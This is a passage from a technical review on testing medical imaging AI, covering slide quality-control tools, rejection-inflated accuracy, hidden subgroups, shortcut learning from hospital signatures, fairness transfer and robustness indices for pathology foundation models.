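No direct replication of the contamination experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), which examined real blood on 183 slides of brain and spinal cord tissue. Blood appeared in 27.0% of the five most heavily weighted tiles per slide with the foundation model Virchow2, 15.7% with H-optimus-0, 4.4% with Prov-GigaPath and 4.0% with UNI2-h. Blood-containing tiles were equally common in correctly and incorrectly classified cases. Newer models can therefore still give weight to irrelevant material, and how much they give depends heavily on the foundation model, but the blood did not seem to cause the errors in this task.

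### Software that checks the slides

Automated quality control looks for defects before the diagnostic model runs. HistoQC, an early and widely used tool, applies hand-written rules to colour, brightness and other pixel measurements. *HistoART* (2025) notes that HistoQC focuses on the quality of whole slides and is less useful for marking individual defects. GrandQC uses neural networks instead. Its artefact detector, trained on 420 annotated slides, outlines folds, bubbles, pen marks, blurred areas, and dark spots or foreign objects. On slides from 19 pathology departments, it detected artefacts covering up to about 20% of a slide's tissue.

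GrandQC scored a Dice of 0.919 to 0.938 for outlining undamaged tissue, depending on the magnification. A high score on this measure can be misleading, because if 90% of the tissue on a slide is undamaged, a program that calls everything undamaged scores 0.947. The GrandQC test slides probably had more damage than in this example, because a technician created the defects on purpose, but a buyer should still ask for the score on each defect. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that GrandQC's Dice for dark spots and foreign objects was only 0.325 to 0.528. The developers attribute this partly to their synthetic threads, which looked like the edges of air bubbles.

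Confusing two defects does no harm if the software simply hides both, but it matters if the software advises staff what to do. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes SlideInspect, a tool that gives each slide a traffic-light rating and recommends no action, a new scan, a new mount or a new section. If SlideInspect mistook a fold for blur, it would recommend a new scan, which would not remove the fold.

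False rejections need a separate test. GrandQC sometimes misclassified the dark pigment of melanoma as air bubbles. Its developers added pigmented melanomas to the training slides, but the error could still occur in heavily pigmented tumours of the eye. A laboratory that automatically discarded areas labelled as bubbles could therefore discard cancerous tissue. The developers suggest ignoring the bubble category for these tumours, which works only if someone already suspects a melanoma.

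In *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*, Koparir, Tarakci Gencer and Sengur (2026) developed fold detectors using 2,127 images, 58% of which contained a fold. In a laboratory where folds are much rarer, a larger share of these detectors' warnings would be false.

A quality tool must also improve the final diagnosis, or at least not harm it. When GrandQC hid the artefacts in the benign colorectal and lung regions, all 25 false tumour findings disappeared, which is good evidence that hiding defects can prevent false alarms. Hiding defects cannot recover a cancer underneath a fold, as the developers acknowledge. To check for missed cancers, the prostate company should run its detector on cancer slides with and without the quality tool and count the cancers it finds in only one of the two runs.

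Strict filtering can discard a lot of tissue for little gain. Parreño Centeno and colleagues found that strictly excluding artefacts from lung cancer training images reduced the pool of tiles by about 43%. After they matched the size of the training sets, performance differed only slightly. They conclude that the right filter depends on the task, and that developers should measure damage separately from deciding how to act on it. A company could then change how much blur it tolerates without retraining the blur detector.

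### Detecting unfamiliar images

An artefact detector recognises the defects in its training data, but it has no category for a new stain or a fragment of bladder. An unfamiliar-image detector instead learns what ordinary images look like and flags anything sufficiently different. One common method measures how far a tile's embedding x lies from the average training embedding μ:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

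Σ describes how much the training embeddings vary and in which directions. A difference counts for less if ordinary tiles often vary in the same way. For example, a difference of 4 is unremarkable in a measurement with a standard deviation of 5, but very unusual in one with a standard deviation of 1.

The developer then has to choose a threshold. If it lets 99% of ordinary tiles through, an undamaged slide with 10,000 tiles will produce about 100 warnings. The software therefore needs a second rule for the whole slide, such as requiring several neighbouring tiles to look unfamiliar, and that rule must still catch a small floater.

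These detectors also depend on which tissue their developers treat as normal. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) tested a detector trained on clean tissue. It wrongly flagged 10.3% of the tissue on four clean slides. Changing how training tissue was selected reduced this to 1.6%. Parreño Centeno and colleagues explain that the original method had left out fat and the thin walls of the lung's air sacs, so the detector had not learned that they were normal. Four slides are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, but the rate fell on all four.

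To test a detector for unfamiliar images, a company needs contaminated and damaged slides, ordinary slides from new laboratories, and rare but valid cases such as unusual cancers. Flagging a rare cancer is useful if a pathologist then reviews it, but dangerous if the software deletes the tile. Irmakci and colleagues doubt that screening for contaminants will work, because the screener would have to distinguish contaminants from rare forms of disease for every tissue and disease. Their objection is strong against a screener that removes tissue automatically, but weaker against one that only refers it to a pathologist, because some false warnings are then tolerable.

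### How rejecting images inflates results

A quality filter can raise the reported accuracy without improving the diagnostic model. The FDA's draft guidance warns that images a filter labels low-quality may actually be good images of difficult cases. Its example is two skin-disease devices with the same diagnostic model, one of which appears more accurate because it rejects more images. The figures below apply this idea to 500 prostate cancers, with one slide each.

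| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers rejected | 40 | 10 |
| Cancers accepted | 460 | 490 |
| Accepted cancers detected | 442 | 460 |
| Reported sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Sensitivity if rejected cancers count as missed | 88.4% | 92.0% |

The strict filter looks about two points better in the reported results, but the software finds 18 more cancers with the lenient filter. Those 18 were among 30 slides that only the strict filter rejected.

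The FDA recommends checking what share of cases the filter drops, examining those cases, and repeating the analysis on the assumption that the model would have failed on all of them. For the strict filter, this worst case gives a sensitivity of 442/500, or 88.4%. The lower 95% confidence limit is 93.9% on the accepted slides alone, which is above the company's 90% floor, but 85.3% in the worst case, so the product fails. The software would have to detect at least 22 of the 40 rejected cancers to pass with all 500 counted.

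The company can narrow this range by switching off the filter and running the diagnostic model on the 40 slides. Pathologists who have not seen the results should also judge whether each slide is readable. If they can diagnose 30 of the 40, the filter is rejecting difficult cases as well as bad images. The company can also compare rejection rates for cancer and benign slides. If the filter rejects 8% of cancer slides but only 4% of benign ones, it may be rejecting slides because of the disease, although cancer slides could also have more defects.

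The same calculation applies to benign slides. If the filter rejects 50 of 1,000 and the software correctly leaves 912 of the other 950 unflagged, the reported specificity is 96.0%, but it falls to 91.2% in the worst case, where every rejected slide counts as an error. The FDA also warns that a filter may leave more patients than necessary without a result. The company should therefore report rejections by laboratory, scanner and patient group, since one hospital that cuts thick sections could account for most of them.

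### When the worst case is too harsh

Counting the cancer on every rejected slide as missed assumes that nobody follows up on the rejection. In a well-run laboratory, a technician rescans a blurred slide and a pathologist reads one that the software cannot analyse. Suppose 24 of the 40 rejected slides are blurred. Once they are rescanned, the filter accepts all 24 and the software detects cancer in 22. The other 16 have folds, and pathologists reading them without the software find cancer in 14.

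The software has now detected 464 of the 484 cancers it could analyse, or 95.9%. It gave no result for the other 16, or 3.2% of all 500. With the 14 cancers found by pathologists, the laboratory has found 478 of 500, or 95.6%. This is much closer to the reported 96.1% than to the worst case, but the company can use this figure only if it has tested these steps. It cannot use the 89.5% unaided sensitivity from Paige Prostate's reader study to estimate how many cancers pathologists will find on folded slides, because that study excluded slides whose artefacts compromised interpretation. The company should also report the original 40 rejections, since each one takes staff time and may delay a diagnosis.

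The worst case is realistic if the software decides which slides a pathologist never reads and treats a rejected slide as negative, or if a rejection produces only a small message that busy staff overlook. Unlike a test of the model on stored images, a study of the laboratory's workflow can measure how often that happens.

Partial rejection is harder to notice. If the software excludes a fold that covers the only cancer on a slide and analyses the rest, it returns an ordinary negative result and the slide is not counted as rejected. *GrandQC* suggests prompting a pathologist to review the slide when the excluded area is large. But half a millimetre of cancer can matter in a prostate biopsy, so a limit based only on area could miss a dangerous fold. The software should therefore also show the pathologist which tissue it did not analyse.

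## Finding weak subgroups and shortcuts

Even a company that counts every rejected slide can miss a serious weakness if it looks only at average performance. Suppose the prostate detector's test set has 900 cancers of a common type and 100 of a rare one, and the software finds 873 of the common cancers and 70 of the rare ones. Its overall sensitivity is 94.3%, and it passes because the lower 95% confidence limit of 92.7% is above the company's 90% minimum. But its sensitivity for the rare type is only 70%, and the rare cancers account for 30 of the 57 misses. The software would still pass if it found only 50 of the 100 rare cancers.

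### Hidden stratification

A label such as "cancer" or "fracture" covers several conditions that look different, so a model with good average performance can still do poorly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In their study, a radiologist divided the cases in three radiograph datasets into narrower groups, and the researchers measured how well a neural network did on each.

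| Task | Overall result | Weak subgroup | Result in subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity 98.1% | Subtle fractures | 90.0% |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity 98.1% | Fractures of the neck of the thigh bone | 91.1% |
| Any abnormality in a limb | AUC 0.91 | Worn joints | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC 0.87 | No chest drain in the image | 0.77 |

The collapsed-lung result is the most serious. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The AUC on those cases was 0.94. The network had apparently learned to recognise the drain, a shortcut that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

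The other results need more caution. The test set had only 38 subtle hip fractures, and the network missed about four of them, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 76% to 96%. The original labels marked only 60% of the images with worn joints as abnormal, so the network had learned from many mislabeled examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that missing a worn joint would do much harm.

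### Searching for weak subgroups

The simplest way to find weak subgroups is to tabulate results by categories that the company chooses before the test, such as patients' sex and age, tumour type, laboratory and scanner. Regulators already ask for some of these results. The table should give sensitivity and specificity at the product's threshold because, as *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out, AUC does not show whether error rates at that threshold are equal across groups.

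A table can only include characteristics that someone thought to record. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung cancer software for CT, split results by slice thickness, reconstruction setting and scanner manufacturer. The researchers left out Canon and Philips because each had too few cases, and merged two spellings of Siemens. Combinations of characteristics have even fewer cases. Three scanners, five laboratories, four age bands and three tumour sizes make 180 combinations, so a test set with 203 cancers averages about one per combination.

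Expert review of errors can find groups that nobody listed. A radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by reviewing the network's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The reviewer also has to look at the cases the software got right. Finding that 60% of missed cancers are small suggests a weakness only if small cancers make up much less than 60% of all cancers. Reviewers can also overlook a rare group that contributes only two or three errors.

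Clustering can automate part of the search for weak subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means to group images with similar embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have spotted the pattern. The method failed for worn joints, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. That difference was too small to draw attention to a group that the researchers already knew was weak.

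Ordinary clustering groups images by appearance and checks the errors afterwards. Automated discovery looks for both at once. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a group S whose average loss, a measure of error, exceeds the average for all cases by more than a chosen margin ε:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε

The group must also be coherent, meaning its members have something recognisable in common. Otherwise, a program could return all the model's mistakes as a subgroup. The search must use images the model was not trained on, because a deep network may fit its training images almost perfectly and leave few errors to find.

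*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests automated discovery on synthetic data and on chest radiographs with detailed annotations, and reports that it can systematically expose performance gaps. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to searching embeddings because training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so images with the same acquisition fault may not end up close together. This is a good reason not to rely on embeddings alone, though in practice networks often fail to ignore such variation, as the hospital recognition experiments below show.

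### Confirming a suspected subgroup

The more subgroups a company examines, the more likely it is that one will look weak by chance. Suppose the detector's true sensitivity is 95% for every kind of patient, and the company divides 2,000 cancers into 40 separate groups of 50. In any one group, the chance of six or more misses, which would put measured sensitivity at 88% or lower, is 3.8%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 40 groups is:

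1 − (1 − 0.038)⁴⁰ = 79%

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 for 40 groups. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged findings that are false. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025, and so on. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones.

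Both corrections make real weaknesses harder to find. With the Bonferroni threshold, the company flags a group of 50 cancers only if the software misses at least nine of them. If the software's true sensitivity in that group were 88%, the company would flag it only about 14% of the time. In a safety test, overlooking a weak group is usually worse than investigating a false lead, so the company should search with a lenient threshold and treat the groups it flags as suspected weaknesses.

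The company then has to confirm each suspicion on new cases. The original group was selected for its bad result, so its measured sensitivity is probably too low even if the weakness is real. The company first writes a description of the group that a pathologist can apply without seeing the software's output, such as "cancer with glands that look almost normal". It then collects new cases that fit. If the software finds 190 of 200 new cancers (95%), the first result was probably bad luck. If it finds 172 (86%), the confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 90.1%, and the weakness is almost certainly real. A cluster that nobody can describe is much less useful, because the company can neither collect more cases by hand nor warn users about them.

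### Predicting the hospital from the image

Besides searching subgroups, testers can look for shortcuts directly, for example by training a neural network to identify the hospital that produced each image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their model correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

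Some of the clues to the hospital were the metal left and right markers. Removing the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients every time, and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model developed and used at a single hospital can learn to use signs of the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

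Recognising the hospital helps a diagnostic model only if disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. In this case, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

This test shows that the information is available, but not that the diagnostic model uses it. It also needs accurate hospital labels. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns against treating a source inferred from an image's metadata as the true hospital.

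### Removing the diseased region

Another test is to hide the part of the image where the disease would appear. Suppose a network detects pneumonia with an AUC of 0.85. The tester blacks out the lungs in every image, trains a new network of the same type, and gets an AUC of 0.70 on new blacked-out images. That is well above chance, so something outside the lungs predicts the diagnosis. Running the original network on the blacked-out images tests more directly what it relies on, but the results are harder to interpret because it wasn't trained on such images.

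The tester should use a mask of the same shape for every patient, since a mask drawn around the disease would reveal its size. A result above chance may still have a legitimate explanation, because illness can change other parts of the body. In pathology, for example, benign tissue near a cancer can look different from tissue in a healthy patient. A stricter test uses only the empty glass on the slide. If a network can still predict cancer, the clue must come from the scanner, the laboratory or the handling of the slide.

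A model may learn a shortcut instead of the disease even when the background is hidden and only the organ is visible. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes networks that were trained on images cropped to the lungs but still used differences between data sources to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia.

### Holding out whole sites

Testers can also keep every image from some hospitals out of training and test the model on those images. A shortcut that works only at the training hospitals won't help it there. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

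Combining the two hospitals had inflated the network's AUC before the fall, because the network could rank nearly every Mount Sinai patient above nearly every NIH patient. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so the fall does not necessarily mean that it lost diagnostic ability. A company that tests at several hospitals should therefore calculate both the pooled AUC and the AUC within each hospital. The Indiana figure is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

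Testing on held-out hospitals cannot reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. If doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, software that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung will do well at a new hospital too.

### Rebalancing or swapping the cue

The most convincing tests change the suspected cue and keep everything else as similar as possible. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied the split of those cases between the hospitals.

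| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network had the lowest score on data from the training hospitals and the highest on the Indiana data. This is strong evidence that the other networks used the hospital as a clue, because the number of patients and the overall share with pneumonia were the same in every set.

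Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources also separated the diagnoses. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. To look for such shortcuts, a tester can also swap a cue between individual images.

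DeGrave and colleagues then exchanged the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, enough to lower a probability of 95% to 6%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and none had as large an effect. The published figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can reverse a result but not how often it does. The researchers also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. They therefore warn that shortcuts may explain part of a detector's success on outside images.

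*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes an extra test that counts other kinds of pneumonia as positive alongside COVID-19. If a COVID-19 detector does just as well on this test, it is probably detecting pneumonia in general.

### Site signatures in pathology slides

Pathology slides also carry traces of the hospital they came from. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides of six cancer types from more than 3,000 patients in TCGA, the public tumour collection. Their networks identified the source hospital with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Networks given only clinical patient data, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of this performance.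 In *Biased data, biased AI*, which used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions, embeddings from a network trained to classify cancers revealed the institution with over 86% accuracy.

Colour normalisation, which adjusts every image towards a common colour range, may not stop a model from recognising which hospital an image came from. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including conversion to greyscale, and the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalisation reduced hospital differences in some simple measures, such as the average amount of red, but had little effect on texture, the pattern of light and dark among neighbouring pixels. Texture can vary with focus, compression and the way a laboratory prepares tissue, which colour correction is not designed to change.

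Normalisation did not completely remove even the colour differences. In a simulation with slides from a single hospital, the researchers added an artificial stain fault to 23 of 69 slides. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and it still had an AUC of 0.934 after greyscale normalisation.

Howard and colleagues compared two forms of cross-validation to find out whether site signatures inflate test results. In both, they divided the patients into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The standard version allowed slides from the same hospital to appear in both training and test data. The other, preserved-site cross-validation, assigned each hospital to a single part and used an optimisation program to keep the share of each outcome similar across the parts.

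| Prediction from the slide | AUC with hospitals shared | AUC with hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

When no hospital contributed to both the training and test data, AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across 58 predictions, and 20 of the 56 that had worked under standard cross-validation no longer did. The researchers controlled the false discovery rate, so chance is unlikely to explain so many failures. Predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, mostly held up. The prostate company should therefore worry less about site signatures in a cancer detector than in software that predicts mutations or survival, though it still needs to run the test.

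AUC can fall even if a network did not use the stain, because hospitals also treat different patients, and a real link between tissue and outcome may exist at only one hospital. Some mutations were also rare enough for AUC to vary widely by chance. Howard and colleagues still recommend normalisation because it often improves accuracy on outside slides. With the best method in their study, the share of predictions that stopped working fell from 36% to 17.5%.

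### Whether newer models still use shortcuts

Most of these experiments used networks from 2021 or earlier, but later work suggests that the problem persists. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, to successive layers of its image network and trained them to detect a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The final probes had a high AUC but poorly calibrated probabilities. Shortcuts seemed to emerge at different depths in the network.

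The researchers conclude that even state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable, but say that firm conclusions need better-annotated data. MedCLIP uses an older image network, ResNet-50, so the experiment is weak evidence about the newest models. But a larger model has no obvious protection if drains or hospital markers still predict the diagnosis in its training data. Buyers should ask for shortcut tests on the version for sale.

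### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Developers can train a model to reduce performance gaps between patient groups, but the improvement may not carry over to other hospitals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six methods to train 3,456 models on chest radiographs from Boston, then tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured fairness mainly as the difference between groups in the share of diseased patients that a model missed.

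With ordinary training, this gap between the youngest and oldest adults reached 20 percentage points for an enlarged heart. Some corrective methods closed it without much loss of AUC. One gave more weight in training to whichever group had the worst results, and another penalised the network if its embeddings revealed the patient's group.

Models with a high AUC on images from Boston reliably had a high AUC on images from elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. The other eight had stronger positive correlations, including one of 0.98 for the combination of fluid around the lungs with age.

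One plausible reason is that a correction fits the patients and equipment at the original hospital. Suppose older patients in Boston often have their radiographs taken lying down, and the correction compensates for cases the model misses in that position. At a hospital where most older patients can stand, the same correction could produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not isolate a cause, and their correlations describe how models rank without measuring how large the gaps become.

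In one study, models whose embeddings contained less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. This could help a developer choose between two otherwise similar models, but it cannot replace measuring the gaps between demographic groups again at each hospital. Fairness also involved trade-offs in some cases. When models were recognising normal radiographs, smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration.

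No direct reply to these findings appears to have been published. A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a foundation model on five chest-radiograph datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists' gaps. These results support the concern about unequal errors, but the study did not test whether a correction carries over.

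### Virtual images for small subgroups

A company may have too few real cases to measure performance in a subgroup at all. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, a study from the FDA, proposes a way to get more information from the cases available. The tester picks three images from the same subgroup and blends them pixel by pixel:

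x = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃, where a + b + c = 1

Varying a, b and c produces many virtual images between the three real ones. The model classifies each image, and the tester records the share assigned to the originals' class. If the model nearly always classifies blends of three COVID-negative patients as negative, but often classifies blends of three positive patients as negative too, it has a "preferred class". It will probably favour that class for unfamiliar patients.

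The researchers tried this with models that predict sex, race, age group or COVID-19 status from a chest radiograph. They trained the models only on Black and White patients in their forties and sixties, then tested them on everyone else. On patients from the training groups, the COVID-19 model was correct for 64.1% of negative cases and 63.8% of positive ones, which showed no bias toward either answer. The virtual images, however, indicated that the model was biased toward predicting "negative". Consistent with this, it was correct for 75.7% of negative cases but only 57.2% of positive ones among patients from other groups.

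It was less useful for race. The virtual images indicated that the model was biased toward the label "White", and the model did assign that label to 71% of patients who were neither Black nor White. But among Black and White patients of unfamiliar ages, it was slightly more accurate for Black patients (78.6%) than for White patients (76.8%), the opposite of what that bias should have produced.

A virtual image has no true diagnosis, so the method cannot estimate sensitivity. Burgon and colleagues also say that it cannot rank two models by how well they will generalise, and that they do not know how many real images it needs. They tested one type of network on one image collection and did not examine differences between hospitals or scanners. In pathology, blending three tiles would also create overlapping nuclei that no tissue contains.

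The prostate company expects only about six hormone-treated cancers among its consecutive cases. Six slides can form 20 sets of three and thousands of blends, but all of those images would still come from six men. If the model tended to classify them as benign, the company would have good reason to collect the 196 treated cancers it needs for a real estimate. Finding no such tendency would not justify skipping that collection.

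## Testing foundation models and systems that draft reports

Many developers no longer train their own encoder, the part of the software that turns a tile into an embedding. They use another organisation's foundation model as the encoder and train only a small network that turns the embeddings into a diagnosis. A shortcut in the foundation model can therefore reach every product built on it, not just one company's.

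### Weaknesses inherited from a shared encoder

Suppose three companies build detectors for prostate, breast and colon cancer on the same encoder and leave the encoder unchanged. If a new scanner shifts the embeddings, all three detectors receive the shifted embeddings. The effect on their results may still differ, because each company trained its own final network on its own slides, and one network may rely on parts of the embedding that another ignores. Each company therefore has to measure the effect in its own product.

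A second product is also less useful as a safety check if it shares an encoder with the first. Suppose a hospital runs two detectors that each miss 5% of cancers. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss 25 of every 10,000 cancers. If they share an encoder and miss exactly the same cancers, both will miss 500. Real products would fall in between, so a hospital that buys a second detector as a safeguard should ask which encoder each one uses.

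The product maker often cannot find out which images the encoder was trained on. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, most leading pathology encoders were trained on private slides from one institution or a few health systems. Without a list of those slides, the product maker cannot check its external test set for leakage.

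Overlap between training and test data can distort comparisons even when the training data are known. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) ranked 20 encoders by robustness on three slide collections. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA, came first on TCGA slides and seventh on lymph node slides from elsewhere. Overlap probably explains part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because Midnight-12k also came first on the third collection and other encoders trained on TCGA had no such advantage.

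### Testing the embeddings directly

A tester can examine an encoder before anyone builds a diagnostic product on it. The simplest test is to freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital from the embeddings. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this test for chest radiographs. The researchers train each probe on 7,000 images per source and measure how often it correctly identifies the source of new images. With two sources, guessing would be correct 50% of the time. They repeat the test after tuning the encoder to detect pneumonia, because tuning could restore hospital information that earlier training had reduced.

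BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that probes identified the source hospital from the embeddings of 20 pathology foundation models with 88–98% accuracy. Testers who rejected every encoder that contained hospital information would therefore reject all 20. It is more useful to measure whether the hospital or the disease has more influence on the embeddings.

Researchers measure how much the scanner influences a foundation model's embeddings by looking at an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings. Some products show these neighbours to the user. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) gives the example of a pathologist who searches a database for similar cases. If the scanner dominates the embeddings, the search returns tissue with matching colours from the same scanner instead of tissue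 with the same disease from another laboratory.

### The robustness index

In January 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed the first robustness index. For every image they found the 50 nearest neighbours, and then divided two totals:

R = neighbours with the same diagnosis / neighbours from the same hospital

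A value above 1 means diagnosis has more influence than hospital. Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

BIFOLD and the Berlin company Aignostics later built PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 tiles, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 medical centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. PathoROB kept the name "robustness index" but changed the formula. It counts only two kinds of neighbour: those with the same diagnosis from another hospital (SO), and those with another diagnosis from the same hospital (OS). It adds up each kind over all the images:

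RI = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS)

The index runs from 0, where hospital dominates, to 1, where diagnosis dominates. It excludes neighbours that match on both features or on neither, because they do not show whether hospital or diagnosis made the images similar. It also excludes neighbours from the same slide.

Suppose a cancer tile from hospital A has these seven nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Diagnosis | Hospital | Type |
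|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | A | Ignored |
| 2 | Benign | A | OS |
| 3 | Cancer | B | SO |
| 4 | Cancer | A | Ignored |
| 5 | Cancer | C | SO |
| 6 | Benign | B | Ignored |
| 7 | Cancer | B | SO |

This tile has three SO neighbours and one OS neighbour, so on its own it would give an index of 3/4, or 0.75. The 2025 formula gives 5/3, or 1.67, because five neighbours share the diagnosis and three share the hospital. A buyer who sees a "robustness index" of 0.9 needs to know which formula produced it, because on the older scale 0.9 means that more neighbours share the hospital than the diagnosis.

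The number of neighbours also matters. De Jong and colleagues used 50, and *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25 with its version of the index. For each dataset, PathoROB finds the number of neighbours at which each encoder classifies the diagnosis best, then uses the median for all encoders.

### Scores and missing tiles

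*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models tested in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. These scores are averages, which hide large differences between datasets. Grisi and colleagues recalculated the index on Camelyon, a collection of lymph node tiles from breast cancer patients in the Netherlands. The index counts only SO and OS neighbours, and most tiles had none among their 11 nearest neighbours, so they did not contribute to the score. The first SO or OS neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest.

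They therefore proposed a different measure, CRoMa, which searches outward from each tile until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each kind. It then compares their average distances, d:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive value means that neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital (SO) are closer than neighbours with another diagnosis from the same hospital (OS). At Virchow2's median of 0.20, the OS neighbours are 1.5 times as far away as the SO neighbours. The table shows eight of the 20 pathology encoders and, for comparison, DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday images.

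| Encoder | Robustness index | Tiles that count towards it | Tiles with CRoMa of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 38.3% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31.4% | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 13.0% | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.375 | 14.4% | 47.0% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12.1% | 99.3% |
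| DINOv2-B | 0.561 | 68.0% | 34.5% |

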